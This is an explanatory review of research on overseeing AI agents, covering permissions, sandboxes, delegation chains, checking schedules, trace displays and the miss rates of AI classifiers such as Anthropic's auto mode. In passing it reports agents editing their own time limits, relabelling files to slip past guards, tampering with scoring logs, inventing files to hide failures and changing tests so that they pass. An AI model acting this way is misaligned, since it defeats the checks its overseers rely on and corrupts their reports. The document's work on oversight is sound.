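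Finally, the theory assumes that the agent can't choose a forbidden decision. Sakana's AI Scientist could edit its own time limit and tried to do so. Anyone setting limits for an AI agent therefore has to decide how to enforce them as well as where to put them.

### Minimal and maximal prompts

Passi and Singh distinguish two ways of steering an agent. Configuration sets boundaries, such as which folders the agent can open. Guidance helps the agent work within those boundaries. For example, a user can supply background, revise the agent's plan or solve part of the problem in advance. The fruit-fly laboratory's argument over minimal and maximal prompts was about guidance, because a minimal prompt left the method to chance and a maximal one did the agent's work for it.

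A minimal prompt made the agent's assumptions easier to see, because the agent had to supply more of the method itself. The team also worried that a result from one scientist's carefully tuned prompt might be poor evidence of how the agent would perform for a colleague who worded the request differently. They therefore treated whether the agent succeeded across different wordings of a task as a separate question from whether it succeeded repeatedly with the same wording.

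For everyday work, a sensible compromise is to state only the parts of the method that the result depends on. The laboratory could have given the agent its five-word norm, "compute per fly, then average", which excludes using one fly for the whole group. The invoice program's owner could write "Round once, on the total" and leave the choice of functions to the agent.

Picking out those few sentences takes knowledge of the subject and some idea of how the agent might go wrong. Passi and Singh warn that steering alone doesn't guarantee effective oversight. The agent may also fail to follow the instruction, so an owner may want limits that work even when it doesn't comply.

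### What each kind of limit can stop

An owner can combine several kinds of limit, since each leaves different failures untouched.

| Limit | What it can stop | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Written constraint | A misunderstanding about what the owner allows | An agent that forgets or overrides the instruction |
| Permissions limited to the task | Changes to files and accounts outside the task | A wrong rounding rule in a file the agent may edit |
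| Isolated environment | Damage to the live program or customer records | Faults that the owner later copies into the live program |
| Budget of time or money | An agent that runs on without progress | A harmful step that takes one second |
| List of actions that need consent | A payment or email that the owner would refuse | Harmful actions missing from the list, and careless approvals |
| Plan agreed beforehand | A misread goal | Mistakes and new choices during the run |

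In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, Abdullah X (2026) compared written constraints with enforced ones. In each run, a language model had to arrange work on a confidential file. It could use a specialist inside the organisation or an outside one for a higher reward. The rules forbade sending the file outside without approval, unless someone had authorised the removal of its confidential content.

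When nobody told the models about the restriction, they broke it in 12% of 384 runs. A brief written rule reduced this to 7%, and a detailed one to zero. A software guard that checked the file's current label let through 22 violations, because a model could relabel the file and then send it. Another guard kept track of the original restriction and let no violations through. It blocked forbidden attempts in 51 runs, and in 44 of those the model then finished the task in a permitted way.

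The detailed rule did as well as the better guard, but it stated that converting a file doesn't lift the restriction, which closed the exact loophole in the experiment. Owners rarely have that advantage. The runs were also at most six actions long, so an instruction had little time to drop out of the model's record, and the main experiment used older and mostly cheap models. It remains unclear how well a detailed rule would work over several hours. Using both a rule and a guard is sensible, since a written rule can prevent attempts and a guard can block those that still happen.

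Guards and permissions are easiest to write for things an owner can list. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) argues that restricting the resources an agent can reach is more manageable than restricting everything it might do. The owner of the invoice program can list the two files the agent may edit, but not every possible bad edit. Permissions can also have conditions, such as a region where they apply.

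Permission can also be limited in time. In an example from *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), Alice lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times, and she can cancel the permission earlier if the agent misbehaves. She would also need to decide whether the $50,000 applies to each trade or to all of them together. The agent could still make a foolish trade within these limits.

Tomašev and colleagues would give agents standing permissions for routine, reversible work. For high-stakes work, they would grant access only when the agent needs it and only until the task ends. Amazon's agent Kiro shows the danger of giving agents broad access, since it inherited an engineer's permissions and took down a cloud service. Narrow permissions also help when an outsider tricks an agent, for instance with instructions hidden on a web page. The agent's credentials still work, but the attacker can do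 less with them.

In an isolated environment, the agent can work on a copy of the invoice program without being able to reach real customers. This protects customers only while the isolation holds. In OpenAI's security test, the agents found a shared message board even though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The firm also can't tell from a copy whether the repaired program will work with its real payment system.

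Budgets can stop agents that keep running without making progress, one of the failures that users surveyed by Mittal and colleagues had experienced most often. Passi and Singh mention limits on computing time and on the number of tool calls. The owner should set these limits somewhere the agent can't edit, and keep a saved version of the program in case the budget runs out halfway through a repair. The owner also has to decide whether to tell the agent its limit. In an experiment with shared resources, Abdullah X found that revealing the size of a cap changed how much agents requested, even though the cap stayed the same.

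A spending limit also doesn't ensure that the money buys good work. Tomašev and colleagues point to AP2, a payment protocol that lets a person sign a mandate limiting an agent's spending. AP2 cannot verify that the agent did the work well.

Reversibility is a good guide to which actions belong on a consent list. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email, which the user can undo, with sending one, which the user can't. A rule that the agent must ask before sending would have addressed the main complaint of the students who tested OpenClaw. A list that covers every small edit would work less well, because people who answer many prompts tend to stop reading them.

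### Agreeing on a plan with Magentic-UI

Some systems let the user and the agent write the plan together, which is called co-planning. Magentic-UI, a research system from Microsoft, shows its plan for operating a web browser and lets the user edit it before the agent starts. The user can also take over the browser at any time and must approve irreversible actions.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology firm use an AI agent for three tasks at once. The employees had to put a pizza in an online shopping basket, list all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and work out what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical errors, people and agent together got wrong one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve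 aquarium calculations.

The results were wrong in 16 of 31 attempts, even though users could edit the plan and try again. The researchers had chosen tasks that sometimes caused errors, so the rate isn't typical of everyday use. They also had no comparison group working without a shared plan, so co-planning may still have prevented other mistakes.

Some of the errors would have been hard to prevent by reading a plan. In most of the wrong recipe lists, the agent hadn't scrolled down to the appetiser section of the page. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items in the basket when there were only two, and the user believed the log. Participants also changed their minds during the work about what counted as a correct answer, and a plan agreed at the start can't allow for that.

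Evidence from other tests is more encouraging. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a trial on 162 questions from GAIA, a set of tests for AI assistants, in which a language model played the user. The simulated user was more capable than the agents in one version, and equally capable but with extra information about the task in another. Comparing the two versions helps show whether a user contributes skill or knowledge. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite work on Magentic-UI and two similar systems, Cocoa and CowPilot, as evidence that agents perform better with a person involved than alone. However, a simulated user doesn't get bored or multitask, so the trial may overstate how much a busy person would help.

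### Passing authority along a chain of agents

Limits become harder to maintain when an agent passes part of its task to another agent. The invoice agent might ask a second agent to research the tax rules, and that agent might ask a third to translate a foreign regulation. If each agent passed on a written restriction correctly 95% of the time, the restriction would still be correct after four handovers only 81% of the time.

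*Intelligent AI Delegation*, published by researchers at Google DeepMind in February 2026, is largely about such chains. Tomašev and colleagues argue that delegation transfers authority, responsibility and accountability as well as splitting a task into parts. They want each agent to pass on only the permissions that the next one needs. For example, an agent with access to a whole online drive could issue a token that only lets another agent read one project folder. Each later agent could add restrictions but couldn't remove any.

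They also propose that an agent should hand over work only if someone can verify the result. If a task is too vague or would take too much effort to check, the agent should divide it until the parts are checkable. That would suit a calculation with a known answer, but a check can still miss a bad method, as the fruit-fly benchmark did. Some work also doesn't divide neatly, such as judging whether a researcher has asked a sensible question, which no set of separate tests would settle.

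Accountability would follow the chain of agreements. If the translating agent made a mistake, the invoice agent would hold the tax researcher responsible, and the tax researcher would seek redress from the translator. Because a person can't inspect every link in a long chain, Tomašev and colleagues suggest "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent would have to either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the person for renewed authority.

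An AI agent has no money of its own, so its accepting liability means nothing unless a person or company agrees to pay. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that whoever takes on a task should put down a deposit and lose it if the work proves faulty. The deposit could compensate the owner for a small loss, but one large enough to cover a serious loss might make delegation too expensive.

Tomašev and colleagues report no experiments on these proposals. *AESP* (2026), which proposes a payment system for agents, calls their framework conceptual and says they leave its implementation open. Some of the necessary parts exist separately. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for giving one program limited access to another, works well when a user authorises a single agent. It also reports that, for longer chains of delegation, methods that force each agent to narrow the permissions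 it passes on were not yet in production use.

Abdullah X's experiment comes closest to testing the idea. Its guard enforced a file's original restriction, which showed that software can preserve a limit when an agent changes the file's label. But each run ended once a suitable specialist received the task, so the experiment didn't test whether the limit would survive several handovers.

Common tools aren't ready for such chains either. Tomašev and colleagues note that the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to tools and data, gives an agent access to a whole tool and has no built-in way to restrict the agent to reading. But an owner can already apply a simple version of the firebreak by adding "passing work to another agent" to the list of actions that need consent.

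## How can an agent be checked while it works and after it finishes?

Limits set before a run still leave the agent many choices, and someone has to find out how it made them. Passi and Singh argue that a person can do this only under four conditions. The person must understand what the agent can do, where it tends to fail and how its controls work (knowledge). They must be able to see and interpret its intermediate steps and assumptions as well as its result (observation). They must also be able to direct the work, for example by forbidding certain actions (control), and to pause, redirect or undo it before a fault spreads (intervention).

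In the agent systems that Passi and Singh observed, builders concentrated on intervention, and sometimes control, but neglected knowledge and observation. Passi and Singh think this is partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. Buyers also reward agents that finish without interruptions. When OpenAI launched an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", since they could interrupt the agent or take over its browser. But a stop button is of little use to the owner of the invoice program if they can't easily tell that the agent has moved on to the refund code.

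Passi and Singh did not count products, so their claim may not hold for the whole market. Many agents do display a plan and a running log, but users often can't interpret them, or can't do so quickly enough to act.

### Ninety messages for one question

Magentic-One is a system of five AI agents. One plans the work and directs the others, which write code, run code, handle files and browse the web. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from east to west. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log came to 7,230 words. Reading it at 240 words a minute would take about half an hour, so a person who doubted the answer might check it faster by looking up the birthplaces.

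Most delegated work can't be checked by looking up the right answer, because no reference book lists things like the right repair for a firm's invoice program. Even someone who reads the agents' whole log might not learn why they chose a tool, dropped a constraint or treated one reply as authoritative.

*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson et al., 2025) presents AGDebugger, a tool for finding faults in such systems. Users can step through messages one at a time, see an overview of a long conversation, and return to an earlier point to edit a message and let the agents continue from there. This should help users locate the cause of a fault they already suspect, but busy users first need a reason to suspect one.

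### How often to check

A person who checks an agent's work only at the end may find that an early mistake has spoiled most of it. Suppose a run has 50 steps, the agent gets each one right with probability 0.99, and errors are independent. The probability that every step is right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, so about 39% of runs contain at least one error. Real errors are seldom independent, since an agent that misreads a tax rule will probably get several related steps wrong. Agents also correct some of their own mistakes. Still, an agent that is rarely wrong on any single step can often make a mistake somewhere in a long run.

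In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied when an agent should pause and ask its user to check its work. They first watched eight people supervise existing agents. These users usually looked at the final result and, if it was wrong, read forward from the beginning to find the first bad step. The users then told the agent how to correct that step and waited while it redid everything from there.

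In a simplified version of their model, suppose the owner needs half a minute to check the current state of the work and half a minute to read each past step when looking for a fault. The agent needs half a minute to redo a step. The agent goes wrong at step 12 of 50, and the owner always discovers at the next check that something is wrong.

| When the owner checks | Checks, including one after the repair | Past steps read | Steps redone | Total time |
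|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 51 | 1 | 1 | 26.5 min |
| After every tenth step | 6 | 2 | 9 | 8.5 min |
| Only at the end | 2 | 12 | 39 | 26.5 min |

When a run contains no error, the three policies take 25, 2.5 and 0.5 minutes. If 39% of runs contain one fault and the rest none, the averages are about 26, 5 and 11 minutes, so checking every tenth step is the quickest. But if the agent made errors a tenth as often, checking only at the end would be quicker, averaging 1.8 minutes compared with 2.8 for every tenth step. The best interval therefore depends on how reliable the agent is at the task.

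In Zhou and colleagues' full model, the chance of error and the time for each action can vary from step to step. They tested its schedule with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. The simulated mistakes came from failures of real agents. Compared with checking only at the end, the scheduled checks reduced the average completion time by 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. The experiment did not test checking at every step. One person in the earlier study would rather have done the whole task by hand than check the agent at each step.

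The model leaves out some risks. It assumes that work is plainly right or wrong and that the user finds the faulty step, but in the earlier study people failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. It also minimises time rather than harm. If step 12 emails the invoices to customers, a check at step 20 comes too late, so the owner should check the work before step 12, regardless of the average times. Work done by a bad method can also pass a check of the current result, as happened with the fruit-fly shortcut.

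### Better displays of the agent's work

A well-timed pause is useful only if the person can then see what is wrong. Agents commonly provide a trace, a record of their steps with explanations and sometimes screenshots. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies on whether people can find errors in the traces of the agent Magentic-UI. In the first study, which used the ordinary display, the agent often could not find the child's price for an aquarium pass and estimated it instead. This happened to six participants, and only three noticed.

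For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A "citation" display explained the answer in a paragraph, with links to screenshots. A "specification" display listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Twelve people used each display to judge whether finished answers were right.

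| Display | Right verdicts on wrong answers | Right verdicts on all answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 6.5 min |
| Citation | 52% | 63% | 6.5 min |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 8.7 min |

Each display came with its own set of three questions, so easier questions could explain part of the difference. The participants' reasons are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent visited a sensible website and looked for the price, while leaving out that it never found one.

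In the third study, the researchers combined the list of requirements and assumptions with the full trace and linked each item to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one. Half the answers were wrong.

Participants gave the right verdict 77.1% of the time with the new display and 72.9% with the old one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The new display therefore did not help them catch more errors, and the slight gain in accuracy came from rejecting fewer correct answers.

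Participants who correctly identified a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one, although chance could also explain this difference. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. That difference is large, but its confidence interval only just excludes zero. In this small study, the clearer display seems to have made people more confident in their mistakes without reducing how often they made them.

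The display's design may explain this. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand but based them on the agent's own trace, so a requirement got a green tick even when the trace wrongly claimed that the agent had met it. The list made the agent's claims easier to read but did not test them. Participants could also use the web to redo a task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the displays.

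The list of assumptions still seems worth keeping, and participants praised it. A line such as "Assumed that tax is rounded once, on the total" would show the owner the one decision a bookkeeper could settle in a minute. The owner would still have to remember that the list may be incomplete.

### A check tied to the method

Passi and Singh want displays to focus on the few signs that would reveal a serious fault in time to act on it. Their example is the fruit-fly laboratory's task of labelling whether a walking fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. Tracking software had already recorded each leg tip's position in every video frame.

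The lead researcher began by plotting the positions of a fly's left and right front legs over about two seconds. A walking fly moves these legs alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines move together, something has already gone wrong, perhaps because the agent plotted the wrong points. A biologist can see this at a glance without reading the agent's code or explanations.

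The next steps were to calculate the leg's speed, smooth the values and apply a cut-off. In the benchmark's example, a leg that moved at less than 20 millimetres a second counted as on the ground. A more accurate method can be harder to supervise. A trained classifier might separate the two states better, because it could also use the fly's posture and the neighbouring frames, but with a cut-off the researcher could draw a line on the graph and see which movements fell on each side of it.

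The one-frame error from moving data between Python and MATLAB may not show in the plot, because the legs still alternate, the speed rises and falls, and the shaded periods when the fly was walking appear in about the right places. Someone could catch the error by finding the exact frames in which a foot lands in a short piece of video and comparing them with the agent's labels. The plot and the frame count are both quick, and each can reveal a fault that the other would not.

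Before accepting the repair, the invoice program's owner could do a similar check by running last month's invoices and refunds through the old and new versions and listing every total that changed. A change of a cent on a few invoices might be the intended correction. A changed refund would show that the agent had altered more than it reported, but the check could catch this only if one of last month's refunds used the altered code. A bookkeeper could then work out two or three of the changed totals by hand, because comparing the versions doesn't show which one follows the tax rule.

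### Making people stop and think

Designers can also add a cognitive forcing function, a step that requires users to think before they continue. Medicine and aviation used such steps before AI designers did, in checklists and by having doctors name an alternative diagnosis before they settle on one.

In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing functions with 199 people who received advice from an AI. Some participants, for example, had to make their own decision before they saw the AI's suggestion. The forcing functions reduced over-reliance more than explaining the advice did. But people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome, as Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) recount in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*.

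Explanations can also reduce over-reliance when they make an answer easier to check. In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. In five of their studies, 731 people in total tried to solve mazes with a simulated AI's help. When a maze was hard to solve alone but the explanation made the AI's route easy to follow, people accepted fewer wrong answers. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced over-reliance.

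An explanation of a route through a maze is unusually easy to check, because anyone can trace the route and see whether it reaches the exit. The owner can't check an agent's paragraph about why it rounds tax on the total in the same way. A link to the relevant passage in the tax authority's rules would make checking easier. Much of the display in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' last study made the agent's claims easier to find but no easier to test, which may be why it saved users time without helping them catch more errors.

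Both of these older experiments concerned single answers, whereas Ghosh and colleagues applied cognitive forcing to the plans that a language model writes before a longer task. For each of five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and tidying up meeting minutes, 214 participants read the AI's plan and the draft based on it, and judged whether they were ready to use. Three of the plans contained a deliberate fault, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

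Participants then did a short exercise and judged the work again. One group chose a step in the plan and identified an assumption behind it. Another picked the most critical step and predicted what would happen if it failed or changed. A third did both, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

Identifying assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without increasing the mental effort participants reported. Doing both exercises was no better and may have been worse. Yet users found the question about a failed step more helpful, so designers who went by users' preferences would have picked the less effective exercise. The participants were judging written plans, though, and no agent was carrying them out at the time. Ghosh and colleagues also deliberately excluded cases in which a sound plan goes wrong during execution.

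People welcome some interruptions. Most participants in Zhou and colleagues' experiment preferred to check the agent partway through, probably because this spared them a long search and a restart. By contrast, someone who must answer a question before accepting good work sees only the delay.

Mitchell and colleagues propose four kinds of deliberate friction for agents:

- Users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. The invoice program's owner might write "round once, on the total" before reading the plan.
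- Users decide whether and when to see the AI's output, so that they can first try the work unaided.
- At high-stakes moments, the system asks a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?"
- The agent cannot take a consequential step until the user has verified it, and the user may have to choose among several options instead of accepting or rejecting one.

They did not test these proposals. Ghosh and colleagues' experiment gives some support to the question about assumptions, and Buçinca and colleagues' work supports making people commit to a view first. But an owner who delegated the repair because they didn't know how to do it may have no view to record. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend using several mechanisms together, including changes to working hours and training. The poor result from combining two exercises is a reason to be careful about asking a user several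 questions at the same decision point.

The burden on users depends mostly on how often the friction occurs. If a question takes one minute, asking it at 200 permission prompts would add more than three hours, and users would soon learn to type anything that let them continue. Asking it three times, before the agent changes the tax rule, before it edits past invoices and before it puts the program into use, would add three minutes.

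A firm can look for signs that its reviewers have stopped thinking about what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as much, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. These signs are ambiguous because experienced reviewers also get faster. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data for other purposes, such as judging performance.

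### Evidence the agent did not write

The agent's own report is the easiest thing to read after a run, but the model may repeat its mistakes there. In Zhou and colleagues' first study, the most common error was a mismatch between the action the agent listed and what it had done. For example, one agent planning a trip listed the start date as 4 July, but the screenshot showed that it had selected 9 July. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which agents concealed failures by making up files or replacing sources that they couldn't reach.

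An agent's stated reasoning has a similar weakness, because it can leave out what caused an action. Passi and Singh therefore call asking an agent to explain itself a "poor, if not harmful, substitute" for a reliable audit. The explanation can still suggest where to look. The owner should take it seriously if the invoice agent writes that it is changing a test to make it pass, but learns very little if the agent writes that it followed the tax rules.

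Better evidence comes from ordinary software that records or repeats the work independently of what the model writes about it.

| Evidence | What it can tell the owner | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A comparison of the files before and after | Every line that changed, including those in the refund code | Whether the new lines are right |
| A log of commands and their results | What the agent ran, in what order, and which tests failed | Why the model chose those commands |
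| A replay of the saved commands on a copy | Whether those steps really produce the reported result | Whether they were the right steps |
| A separate calculation from the original data | Whether another method gives the same answer | Mistakes that both methods share, such as the wrong tax rule |

Mitchell and colleagues recommend comparing files for routine review. The user sees all the changes together once the agent finishes a sensible unit of work, which makes related edits easier to judge than approving them one at a time. For the invoice program, even a quick look at the list of changed files would show that the agent had edited the refund code. Comparing the agent's summary with the log would also show whether the agent ran the tests it claims passed.

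These records are independent only if the agent can't alter them. The agents that OpenAI tested in July 2026 tried to tamper with the logs of their scoring system, so a log in a folder that the agent can edit is weaker evidence. Comparing files won't show whether the agent sent an email or made a payment. To check that, the owner would need records from the email service or the bank.

An agent given the same request again may choose different steps, so a second success shows that it can do the task but not that the first run was sound. Replaying the first run requires the saved commands, the original data and the starting values of any random processes. Of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with their code, but only 38% came with the starting values or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

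Some older systems kept better records. Ding and colleagues point to the "Robot Scientist" programme, which automated experiments on yeast genes about two decades ago. It recorded its hypotheses and the sources of its data in a form that other software could read. An owner can apply the same principle on a small scale by saving a copy of the program and the test data before the agent starts, and by using separate software to record every command the agent runs.

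## Can another AI system do the checking?

Saved records are useful only if someone examines them, and He and colleagues' study of pull requests showed that agents now produce more work than people can read. People who do look often miss the faults. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised agents on tasks that included some silent defects, of which they resolved 10 of 36 in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. People who rated their own Python skills highly did better, but experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

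An AI reviewer can check every action without tiring, whereas users of Claude Code have come to approve 97% of its permission prompts. In August 2026 Anthropic therefore began making "auto mode" the default for new sessions on several of its plans. In this mode, an AI system reviews the agent's actions.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic explains that auto mode sorts an agent's actions into three groups. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead unchecked, as do commands that the user has allowed with a narrow rule. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can inspect and undo them later. Everything else, including other typed commands, web requests and work that the agent passes to other agents, goes to a classifier, a language model that takes the place of the human approver.

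The classifier first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model reviews it again, writing out its reasoning before deciding. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. This prevents the agent's explanations from swaying the classifier towards a bad decision, and keeps instructions hidden on a web page from reaching it directly. But without the tool results, the classifier can't always distinguish details the agent looked up from ones it made up.

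When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user.

An agent in auto mode could change both the rounding rule and the refund code without the classifier checking either change, because both files are in the invoice program's folder. The classifier would check a command that emailed invoices to customers. Auto mode replaces permission prompts, but the owner still has to find out whether the repair is right.

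### Anthropic's comparison with manual review

The main evidence for auto mode is the planted-command study, in which it blocked 89% of 1,053 dangerous commands and paid testers refused 13.6%. The figures that Anthropic gives for each side's unique catches imply the following results:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

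Unlike the testers' block rate, auto mode's did not fall as sessions got longer. But Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in this study, and that number matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053.

An earlier Anthropic post reports that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for such cases could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

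The quick first decision alone would have missed 6.6% of those 52 cases, but it would have blocked 8.5% of the employees' ordinary actions. The second look removed most of the false alarms but also let more dangerous actions through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who already reviews every action carefully.

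Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A language model graded the sessions. Users had chosen their own mode, so differences between the users or their tasks could explain part of the gap.

Anthropic ran or paid for all of these tests of its own product. The tests support the claim that auto mode catches more of the obviously dangerous commands than people who click through prompts do, but they don't compare it with a careful reviewer who knows the project.

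### What independent tests found

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 requests that left the target or the acceptable level of risk unclear. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, partly because more than a third of the 253 were file edits that it does not check. Of the 160 actions that auto mode's classifier checked, it let through 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

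| Test of auto mode | Share of bad actions it let through |
|---|---|
| Artificial data leaks (Anthropic) | 5.7% |
| Planted dangerous commands (Anthropic) | 11% |
| Real cases of agents going too far (Anthropic) | 17% |
| Ambiguous requests, actions that the classifier checked (Ji and colleagues) | 70.3% |
| Ambiguous requests, all actions (Ji and colleagues) | 81% |

Ji and colleagues chose ambiguous requests to stress the system, and they tested a version from before April 2026. Their figures can't be applied to ordinary use, but they show how much any single miss rate depends on the cases the tester picks.

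In a newer test, *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain one reason for the misses. The same command can do different things in different projects. For example, a command to clear out temporary files runs whatever instructions the project's build file contains, and in one project these might also delete the source code. A reviewer that reads only the command can't tell whether it will do so.

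Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks with harm hidden in a tool that the user had asked the agent to run. With auto mode, 62.7% of these tasks ended in harm, compared with 14.8% of a broader set of 682 tasks.

The researchers' own system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the project. It then gives an AI approver a short list of the effects, such as which files changed and whether the command tried to reach the internet. If the approver refuses, Caper restores the copy to its earlier state. When Caper replaced the classifier in Claude Code, harm fell to 6.9% of the hidden-harm tasks and 10.0% of the broader set.

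The evidence about effects mattered more than strictness. Each dangerous task had a harmless twin with the same request and command. Caper's approver blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins without the list of effects and 1.0% with it. Wu and colleagues were promoting a rival to auto mode, and they ran auto mode's classifier on an OpenAI model, so Anthropic's own model might have done better. Caper also can't undo anything that happens outside the isolated copy, so they disconnected it from the internet.

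In another test, auto mode was more lenient than four other systems that restrict agents, but it also blocked less legitimate work. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared the five on office, travel and banking tasks. It measured how many unneeded actions each system would allow, giving an irreversible payment to a stranger 27 times the weight of a harmless read. Auto mode scored 0.30 on a scale where 1 means allowing everything, while the other four scored between 0.08 and 0.13 in their standard set-ups. Auto mode refused at most 2.5% of a set of legitimate actions, while the others refused between 5% and 40% of them.

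### AI that helps a person judge

Auto mode makes most decisions in the person's place. Research on scalable oversight also looks for ways AI can help people judge work they couldn't judge well alone. For example, an AI critic might point out possible faults, or two AI systems might argue opposite sides while a person decides. *READY or Not* (2026) credits this research with the idea that supervision is a costly resource that organisations have to budget.

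Early results were mixed. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that CriticGPT, an AI critic from 2024, outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than it did alone. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, ran a larger experiment in which people and an AI system checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. They ran the AI checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by the share of runs that agreed. People then made the decision on the 280 sentences where it was least confident.

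| Who judged the sentences | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| One person, on average | 75.1% |
| A majority vote of several people | 80.6% |
| The AI checker alone | 87.7% |
| The AI checker, with people deciding the 280 uncertain cases | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing the AI's search results and quotations | 91.3% |

Dividing the cases worked because people did better than the AI on the 280 sentences that were hard for the AI. The AI was right on 60.5% of them, and the majority answer from people was right on 71.3%.

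The results also depended on what the AI showed people. People who saw its verdict with its reasoning or its confidence did worse than unaided people on sentences the AI had got wrong. Search results and quotations alone helped when the AI was right and did no clear harm when it was wrong. Showing people two AI arguments for opposite verdicts made no clear difference either way.

The last two percentage points in the table may partly reflect practice, because the people who saw the evidence took part later and some had done earlier rounds. In a final round, individuals reached 82.7% without help, and seeing the evidence no longer improved their accuracy. Seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate. Jain and colleagues conclude that designers have to keep adjusting the help as people's skills change. Checking one sentence is also much simpler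 than judging an agent's run, where the method may be wrong even if every sentence of the report is true.

### When both reviewers miss the same faults

A second reviewer helps only if it catches faults that the first one misses. Suppose an agent's work contains 100 faults. The owner, checking alone, would miss 40 of them, and an AI reviewer would miss 20. The number that gets past both is

faults the AI misses × share of those that the owner also misses

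If the owner's errors are independent of the AI's, the owner misses 40% of the 20 faults the AI missed, so 8 get through. If the owner misses 70% of them, 14 get through. If the owner misses all of them, all 20 get through, and the owner's check adds nothing to the AI's. Multiplying the two miss rates gives the right answer only when the errors are independent.

In the planted-command study, auto mode missed 116 commands. The testers caught 6 of these, but would have been expected to catch about 16 if their errors had been independent of auto mode's. The commands that auto mode missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too. Together, auto mode and the testers would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, barely more than the 89.0% auto mode stopped alone.

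Two AI reviewers may share even more mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers 71 models gave to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Errors were more alike among models from the same company, and also among accurate models from different companies. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated weaker models because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

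In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Adding more models may not solve this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. By comparison, if 15 models each chose correctly between two options 80% of the time and made independent errors, a majority vote would be right more than 99% of the time.

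These studies measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both fail, but the owner needs to know how often the second fails when the first does. Some of the agreement may also come from wrong answers that would tempt anyone. And the questions had short answers, while reviewers of agents have to find faults in long work.

People and AI reviewers can also both be misled by work that looks professional. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked advanced models to compare pairs of research proposals that were identical except for one planted flaw. The models missed many of the flaws, and the order of the proposals affected their verdicts. They also favoured specific detail and conventional methods, even when the flaw was in those details or methods. A human reader may find the same proposal convincing for the same reasons.

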